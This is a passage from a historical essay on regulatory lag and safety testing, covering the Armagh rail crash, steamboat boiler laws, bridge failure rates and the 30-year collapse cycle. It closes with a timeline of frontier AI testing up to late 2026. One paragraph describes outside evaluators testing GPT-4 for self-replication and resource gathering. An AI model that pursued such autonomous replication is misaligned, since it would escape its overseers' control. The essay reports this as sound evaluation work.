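The driver could work the brakes on every carriage, but the engine applied them by drawing air out of a pipe, so they came off when the crew disconnected it. One handbrake and some stones under the wheels then held ten vehicles on the hill. The front part of the train rolled back slightly as it started and nudged the ten vehicles, which ran about a mile and a half downhill into the next train. The crash killed 80 people.

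In an automatic brake, the vacuum holds the brakes off, so a break in the pipe puts them on. The Board of Trade's inspector concluded that automatic brakes would in all probability have prevented the disaster.

Railwaymen had known about this remedy for years. Adams's *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879) already had chapters on the Westinghouse brake; interlocking, which stops signalmen from setting points and signals that conflict; and the block system, which keeps a train out of a section of line until the train ahead has left it. The Board's inspectors had been urging the companies to adopt all three, but could not compel them.

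The minister's answers in the Commons, recorded in Hansard for 15 July 1889, show how little this had achieved at Armagh. The company worked 23 of its 518 miles, about 4 per cent, on the block system. None of its engines or carriages had a brake that met the Board's requirements. The Board also recommended a brake vehicle with a guard at the tail of every train, but could not enforce that either.

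The Irish Statute Book's *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* is dated 30 August, 79 days after the accident. According to The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster*, Parliament rushed the law through that summer, ending the companies' success in arguing that they should regulate themselves.

Festipedia's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1889* quotes the Act's wording, which says the Board "may from time to time order" a company to adopt the block system, interlocking and continuous brakes. Each order set its own time limit and could allow exceptions. The 79 days therefore cover only the time until the Board gained the power to give these orders, and the companies complied later.

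We could also start the count earlier. The National Railway Museum's *Death, Danger and Disaster on the Early Railway* calls Armagh strikingly similar to an accident at Abergele, in Wales, on 20 August 1868, when runaway goods wagons loaded with paraffin ran into a passenger train and 33 people died. Counting from Abergele makes the lag 21 years. But the match is imperfect because the 1889 Act required continuous brakes only on trains carrying passengers, and such brakes would not have held loose goods wagons. It is safer to say that the remedy was at least ten years old when the Act passed, since Adams had described it in print by 1879.

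### Three steamboat laws

An effective law for American steamboats took much longer. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the early debates in Congress as a series of reactions to spectacular explosions. The *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13 people, and a bill for an inquiry into banning high-pressure boilers failed in the House. The *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60. That led to the Franklin Institute's experiments and to an inspection bill in 1832, which also failed. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150, and Congress passed its first steamboat law that year.

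The 1838 law required boiler inspections twice a year but did not specify what inspectors should check. Federal judges, who knew little about boilers, chose the inspectors. People who did know about boilers were often disqualified because they had money in the business. An inspector's only income was the five dollars the boat's owner paid him for each inspection, so he had good reason to be lenient. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn very little about a boiler's strength just by looking at it.

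The law was also meant to make owners careful by requiring courts to presume negligence if a boiler exploded, unless the owner could show otherwise. Few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

In 1852 Congress replaced this system for passenger boats with one that had a definite test. Each year the inspector had to fill the boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. This was a proof load, like the locomotives on a new bridge, but repeating it every year could reveal a boiler that had weakened with age. The law also made the government pay the inspectors, and it required licences for engineers and pilots, quality stamps on boiler plate, and a safety valve in a locked case.

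President Fillmore signed the 1852 law on 30 August, 33 days after at least 70 people died in the loss of the steamboat *Henry Clay* on the Hudson. That was even quicker than the law after Armagh, but it came 14 years after the first law, which people had started complaining about almost immediately.

Inspection still varied from place to place. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, carrying more than 2,400 people and with a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis. Some estimates put the death toll above 1,700. The law already covered defective boilers, but the local inspectors had not kept this one out of service. In 1871, 47 years after the *Aetna* explosion, Congress set up a central organisation to run the inspections, with uniform qualifications for inspectors, and gave it the power to limit passenger numbers.

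Compliance could also decline over time. After the 1852 law, the Treasury Department promoted the Evans safety guard, which used an alloy that melted to warn the engineer if the boiler overheated. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, found that the Treasury had put it on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. It apparently worked badly, and the engineers called it "humbug" and saw it as an attempt to take away control of their machinery. Their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s. The guard tied builders to one invention, the kind of official requirement Brunel had feared, whereas the annual pressure test let them choose how to make a boiler strong enough.

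### Law, markets or research

Historians disagree about how much these laws achieved. In a 1966 article, the historian John Burke described how an unregulated industry failed and increasingly enlightened federal regulation followed. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, similarly credits the laws of 1838 and 1852 with transforming the industry and greatly reducing explosions and deaths.

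Langlois and colleagues thought this account left out the growth in traffic. Passengers and crew on the western rivers travelled about 50 million miles in 1825 and almost 2,800 million in 1860. The number of explosions could therefore stay high while each journey became much safer. Simple averages of their yearly figures give these rates:

| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|
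| 1825–29 | 4.4 |
| 1833–37 | 2.3 |
| 1839–43 | 1.0 |
| 1847–51 | 0.9 |
| 1853–57 | 0.2 |

The rate fell by more than half between the five years before the 1838 law and the five years after it, and by almost three-quarters over the same span around the 1852 law. These drops alone don't show that the laws worked, because the rate had also fallen by about half between the late 1820s and the mid-1830s, when there was no federal law.

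To separate the laws from this trend, the economists fitted an equation to the logarithm of the explosion rate. It allowed for the passing years, the average age of the boats and how crowded they were, and it let the rate drop to a new level after 1852. The drop came out at 1.049 on the logarithmic scale, and since

e^(−1.049) = 0.35

the rate after 1852 was about 65 per cent below what the other factors would predict. The same method found no statistically significant effect for the 1838 law. With only 36 years of erratic figures, it might have missed a small one.

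They also projected the pre-1852 trend forward, as if Congress had passed nothing. The projection for 1853 was 0.95 explosions per 100 million person-miles, and the actual figure was 0.22. The projection fell to 0.37 by 1860 and, at that pace, would have reached 0.22 in about 1864. By this estimate, the law brought about in one year an improvement that would otherwise have taken more than ten.

The main doubt about the law's effect is that several boiler improvements came into wide use at about the same time. Glass gauges let engineers see the water level, and wrought iron replaced cast iron in the ends of boilers. Older pumps stopped when the paddle wheels did, but a separate pump called the "doctor" kept feeding the boiler while the boat stood at a dock, where most explosions happened. If these changes had caused the drop in explosions, it should probably have begun a little before the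 law. The economists tested 1848 and 1850 as starting dates and found no significant effect. Starting dates of 1854 and 1856 worked, but less well than 1852.

They conclude that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. They note that the Franklin Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, while the Commissioner of Patents had 10,000 copies printed of an 1849 report that included long extracts from it. Their conclusion is plausible, but their equation does not measure the effect of research, and it shows a large effect for the 1852 law. Their figures suggest that boatbuilders, engineers and owners made boilers much safer before any effective law, and that a law with a real test then made them safer still. The courts seem to have contributed little, since few people sued.

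### British land boilers

Parliament regulated boilers on passenger steamships from the 1850s but left those in mills and factories unregulated. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* shows that these boilers were unsafe. Recorded explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. From 1863 to 1868, boilers killed 390 people, while railway accidents killed 244 passengers.

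Coroners' juries usually returned a verdict of accidental death, and coroners could not be sure of having money for an expert witness. William Fairbairn, who had tested the railway girder for the Board of Trade, gave evidence at many of these inquests and came to believe that regular inspection would prevent most explosions. In 1851 he was willing to let local authorities or the government organise it. By 1853, according to a biography on Electric Scotland, he thought the owners should do it themselves. The Manchester association he helped found invited 635 firms to join and began work in January 1855 with 271 members. One of its purposes was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

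Insurance companies soon offered inspections too. But in 1870 one company's manager estimated that all the private bodies together inspected fewer than 20,000 boilers, when Britain had between 100,000 and 200,000. The owners who joined were probably the careful ones. If an inspector found a dangerous boiler, his company could refuse to renew the insurance, but the owner could keep using it, and some did, with disastrous results.

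Members of Parliament introduced bills on boilers in 1864, 1869, 1870, 1871 and 1872, and none passed. The chairman of the select committee that studied the question in 1870 and 1871 also sat on the committee of the Manchester association, and four of the select committee's members were cotton-spinners. The select committee rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared owners would take less care if an official had approved their boilers. The Home Office and the Board of Trade each argued that boilers were the other's responsibility.

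Parliament passed a Boiler Explosions Act on 12 July 1882, after an explosion at Batley in Yorkshire killed 16 people. The Act required owners to report explosions and gave the Board of Trade power to inquire into them, but it did not require anyone to inspect boilers beforehand. Private inspection had begun 27 years earlier, and several bills to make inspection compulsory failed later in the 1880s.

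By then boilers were becoming safer anyway. Average deaths fell from 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 a year from 1881 to 1885, although industry was using far more steam. Makers had begun to use mild steel, drill rivet holes and rivet by machine. Private inspection and an 1880 law that made it easier for injured workers to claim compensation may have helped.

Bartrip uses these facts against the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who argued that Victorian governments stepped in when conditions became intolerable. Boilers killed more people than some industries that Parliament did regulate. No evidence could count against MacDonagh's theory if its defenders answered that the public evidently found boiler explosions tolerable. The same is true of any explanation of regulatory lag that measures public pressure only by whether a law followed.

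### Comparing one technology with another

People who want a general figure for regulatory lag often use aviation. The United States passed its Air Commerce Act in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers first flew. Britain had rules by 1920 and the Soviet Union by 1921, 17 and 18 years after that flight. None of these figures starts from a crash, so we cannot compare them with the 79-day delay after Armagh.

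*Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that no formal method exists for measuring regulatory lag. It proposes using three dates: when a capability first appears, when a government formally recognises it, and when a binding rule takes effect. For older technologies, it gives lags of 23 years for aviation, 58 for the telephone and 4 for nuclear power. But it notes that the United States took 55 years to create a dedicated aviation agency and 33 to create an independent regulator for nuclear safety. Whether nuclear power is one of the fastest cases or one of the slower ones therefore depends on whether the lag is measured to a law or to an independent regulator.

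The post finds that AI rules have come quickly by comparison. But it measures the lag for AI from particular products such as ChatGPT, and the lag for aviation from the first aeroplane, which makes AI look faster. The post also gives China two different median lags, 10.2 months and 31 months, because it groups the milestones differently in each case.

It does handle one problem better than most comparisons, because it includes cases that still had no binding rule when its count ended at the end of 2025. The lag in those cases was unknown but already long, so leaving them out would make the delay look shorter than it was. Of the four bridge collapses in the table at the start of this section, only the Tay and Münchenstein led to binding rules, both in less than two years. An average of those two would suggest that governments responded quickly to bridge collapses, but it would omit the Dee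 and Ashtabula, which led to no binding rule.

The choice of technologies adds another bias. Bartrip repeats the historian Richard Tompson's complaint that scholars of Victorian government study successful reforms more than failed ones. Similarly, the Tay Bridge has a large literature, while the boilers that blew up in Lancashire mills, killing a few people at a time, are much less well known. If we look only at disasters that led to a law, disasters will seem to produce laws reliably.

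A study that begins with disasters will also leave out rules that came before them, or describe those rules as responses to accidents that came later. Examples include the Board of Trade's 1842 power to postpone a railway's opening and its 1877 limit for steel bridges. In the United States, aviation industry leaders asked for federal regulation because they thought the public would not trust aeroplanes without it.

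### What went with a short delay

The cases can still be compared with that warning in mind. The table shows the time from a single accident to the next law that dealt with the problem.

| Accident | Deaths | Inspectors in place | Time to a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Henry Clay*, 1852 | At least 70 | Yes, under a weak law | 33 days |
| Armagh, 1889 | 80 | Yes | 79 days |
| Münchenstein, 1891 | 73 | Yes | 14 months |
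| Batley boiler, about 1881 | 16 | Private only | About 18 months, for inquiries only |
| *Sultana*, 1865 | More than 1,700 by some estimates | Yes | About 6 years |
| Ashtabula, 1876 | 92 | No regular ones required | None |
| Norwood Junction, 1891 | 0 | Yes, but only for new lines | None |

The fastest laws seem to have depended on a known remedy. By the summer of 1889, Parliament already knew that automatic brakes worked. Congress could draw on the Franklin Institute's work and on 14 years' experience of the 1838 law's flaws. But a known remedy was not enough to produce a law, since engineers knew how to strengthen the braces at Ashtabula and how to inspect a mill boiler, and no compulsory rule followed in either case.

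Having officials who could take on the new work helped shorten the delay. The Board of Trade already had railway inspectors who had been recommending these brakes, so the 1889 Act only had to turn their advice into orders. Ohio's bill would have had to introduce bridge inspections as well as design rules. Italy restricted ChatGPT within about 120 days of its launch under its existing data protection powers.

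Deaths shortened the delay most when they happened all at once and in public. The steamboat historian Hunter, quoted by Langlois and colleagues, thought legislators responded less to total losses than to "the shock of individual disasters". The accidents at Armagh and Norwood Junction happened less than two years apart, involved the same Board of Trade, and both had a known remedy. Armagh killed 80 people, and a law followed in 79 days. Norwood killed nobody and led to questions in Parliament, though ministers also had less reason to legislate because the railway companies were already examining their own bridges. The *Sultana* shows that even a huge number of deaths does not guarantee a quick response.

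The effect of having only a few owners is harder to judge. The Board of Trade could write to every railway company in Britain, as it did about bridges in 1885, and after 1889 could send each one an order, whereas nobody knew how many land boilers there were. But a small number of large companies can also organise against a rule. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, argues that American agencies put off regulating new technologies while they wait for more information, and that industries use the time to consolidate and gain political strength, so that by the time an agency can justify a rule, the industry is strong enough to defeat it. Britain's railways showed both effects, as they resisted the Board's advice on brakes for years but had to obey once the law changed.

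The owners' aims probably mattered more than their number. Western steamboat owners supported a new inspection system in 1852, partly because they wanted the government to pay for it. At their urging, the 1852 law also dropped the presumption that an explosion was due to negligence. The boiler insurers sent people to London in 1869 to lobby against compulsory government inspection, and the bill died within weeks. *The Old AI*, an essay on the early electricity industry, similarly argues that accidents give private interests, as well as people concerned with public safety, an opening to shape regulation.

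## Whether testing made bridges safer: failure counts and later collapses

Langlois and colleagues could measure how safe steamboats were because they knew both how many boilers had exploded and how far people had travelled on the boats. For American bridges of the same century, there is a rough count of collapses but no good count of bridges. People still quote a failure rate, usually that a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed.

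### One in four

David McCullough wrote in a footnote to *The Great Bridge*, his history of the Brooklyn Bridge, that about forty bridges a year fell in the 1870s, "or about one out of every four built", and some two hundred more fell in the 1880s. Most were highway bridges, though the railway collapses killed more people. Thingfinder's blog post *Something like forty bridges a year fell in the 1870’s* (2020) reprints the footnote.

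Forty failures a year makes 400 in the decade. If that was a quarter of the bridges built, Americans built only 1,600 bridges in ten years, which is far too few. At an average length of 200 feet, they would cover about 61 miles. By the late 1880s the country's railway bridges alone totaled more than 3,000 miles, the distance from New York to Liverpool, and the 1,600 implied by McCullough's figures has to include highway bridges too. Some of the railway total was cheap timber trestle, and much of it was built before or after the 1870s, but that hardly explains a gap of fifty to one.

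An older source for the forty is the engineer George Vose's 1887 book, *Bridge Disasters in America*. Vose counted more than 200 railroad bridges that had broken down in ten years, and bridge-builders told him that at least 200 highway bridges had also fallen. He did not say how many bridges were standing or had been built. Parts of the text are older than the book, since Vose describes newspaper coverage of the Tay disaster as about two years old. His ten years therefore probably began in the early 1870s, which roughly fits McCullough's decade.

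Vose's count must be too low. In February 1879 a 110-foot span at Wilmington, on the Chicago and Alton Railroad, fell under a train of empty coal cars. Nobody was hurt, and according to Vose the collapse drew no comment.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which calls for quantitative safety guarantees for AI, cites McCullough for a stronger claim. It says that about 25 per cent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade, a figure it takes from a 2014 work by Cook. That would be a more than sixtyfold reduction.

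McCullough's forty a year were bridges of any age. The Ashtabula bridge, for example, belongs in his count of collapses but dated from the 1860s. The stronger claim is also more extreme than it looks. If builders worked at a steady pace, the bridges of the 1870s were on average only five years old when the decade ended. Assume that each bridge ran the same risk every year, and let x be ten times that risk. For a quarter to have fallen by the end of the decade,

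1 − (1 − e^(−x)) ÷ x = 0.25

which gives an x of about 0.61. The share of bridges that would fall in their first ten years is then 1 − e^(−0.61), or about 45 per cent. Vose, who was trying to alarm the legislators of Massachusetts, claimed nothing like that.

The figure has kept changing as people repeat it. In lecture slides from USENIX, a computing association, the claim is that a quarter of "iron truss railroad bridges" failed over the whole of the 1800s.

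The modern rate is the share of all standing bridges, old and new, that collapse in ten years. A fair comparison needs the same share for the 1870s, which we can roughly estimate for railway bridges. If half of the 3,000 miles was standing midway through Vose's ten years, there were about 40,000 bridges at an average length of 200 feet, or 16,000 at an average of 500.

| Source | Bridges that fell | Divided by | Result |
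|---|---|---|---|
| McCullough | About 400, of any age | Bridges built in the 1870s, which would have to be 1,600 | 25 per cent |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, 1870s | Only those built in the decade | Bridges built in the decade | 25 per cent |
| Vose's railway count | Just over 200, of any age | 16,000 to 40,000 standing (a guess) | 0.5 to 1.3 per cent |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, modern | Bridges of any age | All bridges standing | Under 0.4 per cent |

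The true rate for the 1870s could easily be several times higher than this guess, because Vose missed collapses and wooden trestles may not have counted as bridges. But even a rate of 5 per cent would be far below 25 per cent. Bridges have probably become much safer, but the claim of a sixtyfold improvement has no real support.

The counts also don't show when the improvement came. McCullough's figures suggest that collapses halved between the 1870s and the 1880s, while the railways were growing quickly. But if his figure of two hundred for the 1880s covers only railway bridges, it is about the same as Vose's for the 1870s.

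### What a test of the iron could prevent

Vose described several collapses in enough detail to show whether a tensile test would have helped. It would have helped at Tariffville, Connecticut, where iron rods held together a wooden bridge. The greatest stress on the rods was 22,000 pounds per square inch. In tests after the collapse, the rods broke at 47,560 pounds, which gave a factor of safety of a little over two. But their elastic limit was only 19,000, so a full load would stretch them permanently. The metal was so brittle that a single hammer blow broke it.

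The Cincinnati Southern Railway's specification would have ruled out the iron in the Tariffville rods. It required a strength of 50,000 pounds, no permanent stretch below 25,000, and a bar that would bend cold without cracking. It also limited the stress in use to 10,000 pounds, so a calculation would have been enough to reject the rods before anyone tested them.

The builder of the highway bridge at Groveland, Massachusetts, guaranteed that each 125-foot span would safely carry 165 tons. Calculation alone could have shown that this was false, however good the iron was. By Vose's figures, that load would have put 50,000 pounds per square inch on the iron, when even the best iron could safely bear at most 15,000 and broke at about 60,000. One span fell in January 1881 under a single team and a little snow.

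Dalrymple and colleagues credit the decline in failures to deeper theory. For struts this is partly right, since engineers needed Tetmajer's correction to the buckling formula. But Whipple's truss calculations dated from 1847, and Vose thought a few minutes of arithmetic would show that most bad bridges were unsafe. The main problem was that nobody was required to do this arithmetic. County officials bought bridges from travelling agents, whose printed specifications obliged the buyer to pay but placed no obligations on the builder.

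Standard loads made it harder to avoid calculating a bridge's strength. In 1875, the year before the Ashtabula collapse, the American Society of Civil Engineers appointed a committee on preventing bridge accidents. It agreed on the loads a bridge should carry and on a limit of 10,000 pounds per square inch for wrought iron in tension on railway bridges. Vose gives nearly the same loads as the committee, from 7,000 pounds per foot for a 12-foot railway span to 2,800 for a 100-foot one. The load per foot is higher on short spans because a locomotive can cover the whole span and its movement has more effect. With a common load, a buyer could compare two bids for the same job and see which builder had left out iron.

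The committee could not agree on enforcement. Two members wanted each state to appoint an expert to approve plans. Two others feared political appointees and preferred to treat a bridge below the standard as evidence of the owner's neglect. The remaining two hoped that public opinion would eventually force the necessary laws.

Specifications also narrowed the choice of design. In *General Specifications for Iron and Steel Railroad Bridges and Viaducts*, Cooper preferred rolled beams for spans up to 16 feet and riveted plate girders for spans from 16 to 70 feet. A railroad that followed such a list had little freedom to try an experimental design, as a railroad president had done at Ashtabula.

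Many collapses began with a derailment. Vose thought that weak floors caused at least half of the most disastrous railway failures. If a train left the rails, its wheels dropped off the ends of the short cross-ties and the engine wrecked the truss. Longer, closer ties and guard timbers would have prevented most of this at moderate cost. Griggs (2021) quotes *Engineering News*, which thought that a device for guiding wheels back onto the rails would probably have saved the train in one collapse. The device needed only "a few pounds of cast iron and a few feet of timber". The journal was promoting the device, so it may have overstated the benefit. If Vose was right about the floors, even perfect testing of iron could have prevented no more than half of the worst railway disasters.

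Steel, better builders and the scrapping of old bridges all came in over the same years. The bridge engineer George Morison predicted in 1889 that wrought iron would soon be "as much a thing of the past as homespun cloth", according to Railway Age's *Timeout for Tech*. Jackson describes how the long railway bridges of the American West depended on a few firms with the necessary skill. He also notes that the much-altered Eads Bridge at St Louis is the only survivor of the great Mississippi and Missouri river bridges of the 1860s and 1870s. A weak bridge that its owner replaces in time never appears in a count of collapses, so some of the improvement may be due to heavier trains, which made old bridges obsolete before they could fall.

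At first, inspection did little to make bridges safer. Twenty-five states had railroad commissions when Vose wrote, but nine of these consisted of one man, who in some cases was paid $500 a year. One state's commissioners condemned the same bridge every year from 1874 to 1877, then ran an engine over it in 1878 and pronounced it "safe for the present".

Modern inspectors are much better at finding weak bridges, but owners don't always act in time. *Observations and Trends among Collapsed Bridges in New York State* (2017) reports that 46 per cent of the collapsed bridges were already rated structurally deficient. About one deficient bridge in 1,200 collapsed each year, or roughly 0.8 per cent in a decade.

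Floods and other effects of water now cause more than half of recorded American bridge failures. A tensile test measures the strength of a material, so it can't show whether a river will wash away the ground under a pier. Cook and colleagues estimate that water causes 1.52 failures per 10,000 bridges a year, or about 0.15 per cent per decade, and found no link to a bridge's age.

Nobody has the figures to show how much each of these changes contributed. Material tests probably helped most when combined with stress limits, because a limit of 10,000 pounds gives little protection if the iron might be as bad as Tariffville's. Material tests alone would have prevented only a minority of the failures Vose described.

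### Four collapses in tested steel

Bridge engineers develop new forms in public view, as Fish (2025) points out in *Bridge Failures and Lessons Learnt*, while most other engineers can build and improve a prototype in private. By the twentieth century, bridge engineers knew the strength of their steel well, but they still had to predict how a larger or thinner structure would behave.

Theodore Cooper, whose specification had done much to standardise American bridges, was the consulting engineer for a cantilever bridge over the St Lawrence at Quebec. Its main span was to be 1,800 feet, longer than the Forth Bridge's. On 29 August 1907, during construction, the lower chords near one pier buckled and the southern half of the bridge fell. The collapse killed 74 people, according to an article from the Geophysical Institute in Alaska.

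Cooper had lengthened the span from 1,600 feet, and the designers did not properly calculate the extra weight until much of the steel had been made. Each compression chord consisted of several upright plates joined by light latticing. Engineers had proposed latticing as a remedy for the loose braces at Ashtabula, but at Quebec it was too weak to make the plates act together. A Canadian royal commission found that the steel itself was good. A strong steel is hardly any stiffer than a weak one, so it resists buckling little better, and no tensile test could have revealed the danger. Engineers needed to test large built-up struts until they broke, and nobody had done this with one of nearly this size.

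The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in the state of Washington, opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November. Its main span was 2,800 feet long and its deck only 39 feet wide, one seventy-second of the span. Its designers had treated wind load as a steady sideways push, as the British committee did after the Tay Bridge collapse. A wind of about 42 miles an hour destroyed it. That speed corresponds to a pressure of only 6 to 9 pounds per square foot, scaling down from the range Stokes gave the Tay inquiry.

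The deck was strong enough for that push but too flexible. As it twisted, the wind's force on it changed in time with the movement and added energy on each cycle, until the hangers broke. Engineers could have discovered this beforehand only by testing a flexible model in a wind tunnel. A professor at the University of Washington was running such tests when the bridge fell.

The Silver Bridge, which crossed the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia, collapsed on 15 December 1967 after 39 years in use, killing 46 people. It hung from chains of steel eyebars, which are flat bars with a hole at each end for a pin. Each link had only two bars, side by side. Corrosion and stress had together caused a crack about an eighth of an inch deep to grow from the edge of one hole. The bar snapped, the other bar in the link slipped off the pin, and the whole bridge fell.

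Vose had assured his readers that good iron under a moderate load does not deteriorate. His evidence included rods that had lost none of their strength after sixty years in a bridge. He was right that iron does not turn crystalline, but a tensile test on sound metal cannot predict where a crack will start. An inspector could not have seen the crack at Point Pleasant without taking the joint apart.

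Two box-girder bridges collapsed during construction in 1970. A box girder is a hollow beam of thin steel plates, a descendant of the Britannia tube. The collapse at Milford Haven in Wales killed four people, and the collapse of the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne on 15 October killed 35. A third box girder fell near Koblenz, Germany, in November 1971 and killed 12, according to the bridge engineer Ian Firth in *Learning from history*.

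Thin plates in compression buckle for the same reason as thin struts. During construction, they can also carry loads that they will never carry in the finished bridge. At Milford Haven, a plate over a pier buckled while the girder extended, unsupported, towards the next pier. At Melbourne, workers were removing bolts to flatten a buckle when the span collapsed.

| Collapse | What tests of the steel left out | What followed | Delay |
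|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, 1907 | Buckling of very large built-up struts | A much heavier bridge opened in 1917 | 10 years |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Twisting of a flexible deck in wind | A replacement tested in a wind tunnel opened in 1950 | 10 years |
| Silver Bridge, 1967 | Slow cracking inside a joint | Congress ordered national inspection standards in 1968, and they took effect in 1971 | 8 months to the law, over 3 years to the standards |
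| Milford Haven, 1970 | Buckling of thin plates during construction | A British committee issued an interim report in June 1971 and new design rules in February 1973 | A year to the interim report, under 3 years to the rules |

The first two delays are measured from the collapse to a new bridge because neither collapse led to a single rule with a clear date. In both cases engineers changed their practice gradually, but in less than ten years.

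The British committee, under Alec Merrison, also changed who checks a bridge by calling for one independent check of the permanent design and another of the contractor's method of putting up the bridge. It also asked for a clear division of responsibility and enough qualified supervisors on site. Hazel McDonald, Scotland's chief bridge engineer, writes in the foreword to Fish that engineers now take independent checks for granted on new bridges. She adds that existing bridges far outnumber the new ones built in any year.

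### A collapse every thirty years

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker noticed that major bridge collapses seemed to come about every 30 years: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and the box-girder bridges in 1970.

Sibly's doctoral thesis dealt with failures caused by "the extrapolation of existing design or construction procedures to fit new situations", as American Scientist quotes it. The first engineers to use a new type of bridge know how little they understand it, so they leave wide safety margins. Their bridges stand, and later engineers make the spans longer and the members lighter. An effect that did not matter in the early bridges, such as the twisting of a deck, grows with each change until a bridge collapses. Henry Petroski took up the idea and suggested that thirty years is about the time one generation of engineers takes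 to replace another.

The mechanism fits several cases well. Stephenson made the trussed girder longer with each bridge, Cooper lengthened the Quebec span, and suspension bridges had been getting more slender for years before Tacoma Narrows. Scheer's book on failed bridges traces many failures to a vital problem that engineers had overlooked or underestimated. But none of this requires failures to recur every thirty years.

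The ages of the designs do not fit such a cycle either. The trussed girder was about eight years old when the Dee Bridge fell. Firth calls steel box girders a relatively new technology that had developed rapidly in the 1960s, so most of their designers were the first generation to work on them. The Quebec Bridge fits if we count from the first American railway cantilever, which opened in 1877, but not if we count from the Forth Bridge, which was only 17 years old when Quebec fell. The regular gaps are between collapses of different kinds of bridge, and it is hard to see why the failure of one kind should determine when the next kind fails.

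Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents, according to Engineers Ireland's *The 30 year failure cycle*, but based their 30-year cycle on only a handful. Bridgeforum's *Bridge Failure Database* lists twelve collapses in the United States alone between 1886 and 1904, a period between the Tay and Quebec disasters when the cycle implies there should have been few. The Münchenstein bridge also collapsed in that period, in 1891. A study of large metal bridges can reasonably leave out a small wooden one, but it is less clear why it should leave out Münchenstein, given the Swiss designers' pursuit of lightness.

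A prediction is a better test because nobody can choose the cases in advance. The next collapse was predicted for about 2000. In *Past and Future Failures* (American Scientist, 2004), Petroski offered footbridges as the latest example. The best known, London's Millennium Bridge, closed soon after opening in 2000 because it swayed when people walked on it, but it never fell. On 1 August 2007, a motorway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed and killed 13 people. Petroski told Discover that 2007 "might still be in the range".

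If a collapse seven years late counts, one seven years early should too. The window around 2000 then runs from 1993 to 2007, which is 15 years out of every 30, and a collapse at a random date has an even chance of landing in it. With three suitable collapses in a thirty-year period, the chance that at least one fits is

1 − (1/2)³ = 0.875

The Minneapolis bridge also fits the mechanism poorly. It was 40 years old and of an ordinary type, and it failed because some of the plates joining its members were half as thick as they should have been.

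The original gaps are closer to thirty years than this wide window requires, so Brady (2013), in *The 30 year failure cycle*, was right to treat coincidence as an open question. To settle it, somebody would have to list every new type of bridge and record how far engineers extended its design and whether it failed. Sibly and Walker's examples all ended in failure, so they leave out any types that grew longer and lighter without a disaster.

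## How testing of frontier AI formed, 2023 to December 2026

We can start counting for frontier AI before a disaster, unlike for the bridges Sibly and Walker studied. By early December 2026, no accident with a frontier model had killed people on the scale of the Ashtabula or Tay bridge collapses, although families had sued AI companies over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Outside testers had been examining frontier models for almost four years by then.

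A testing regime needs tests, testers, pass marks and consequences, and in AI they arrived at different times.

| Date | Event | What it added | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI reports outside tests of GPT-4 | A test and a tester | No |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes a safety framework | Pass marks | No |
| November 2023 | Britain and the US announce government institutes | Testers | No |
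| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | Nothing | No |
| August 2025 | EU duties on the largest models begin | A duty to test | Yes |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | A duty to publish and report, with fines | Yes |
| About June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Federal testing before release | No |
| August 2026 | EU power to fine begins | Consequences | Yes |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Outside auditors | No |
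| December 2026 | Six companies agree dates under the accord | Deadlines | No |

### Testing GPT-4 from outside

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Its system card, the document in which a company reports on a model's risks, describes two kinds of outside testing. More than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity tried to get early versions to give harmful answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Californian non-profit whose evaluation team later became a separate organisation, METR, tested whether the model could copy itself, gather money and computing power, and keep itself running.

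To test whether GPT-4 could replicate on its own, ARC broke the problem into smaller tasks, such as setting up a language model on a new server or hiring someone online to do a simple job. In these preliminary tests, GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating.

This was a real test by an outside group, but ARC did not have the final version of the model and could not train it further for the tasks. OpenAI had not published a rule for what it would do if the result was bad. ARC could report its findings, but only OpenAI could decide whether to release the model.

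### Institutes that had to ask

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders. Governments then set up their own testing bodies. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park. The United States put a similar institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency, formerly the National Bureau of Standards. American manufacturers had opposed letting the Bureau enforce specifications for steel, and the new institute had no enforcement power either.

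The institutes needed developers' agreement to get access to models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the American institute test their major new models before and after release. That November, the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards.

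Neither institute could demand access to a model or delay its release. The railway inspectors of 1840 could not delay the opening of a line either, but they had a legal right to enter it and inspect the works.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the largest models to give the US government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Both the British and American governments kept their AI safety institutes but renamed them. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

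### Pass marks inside the companies

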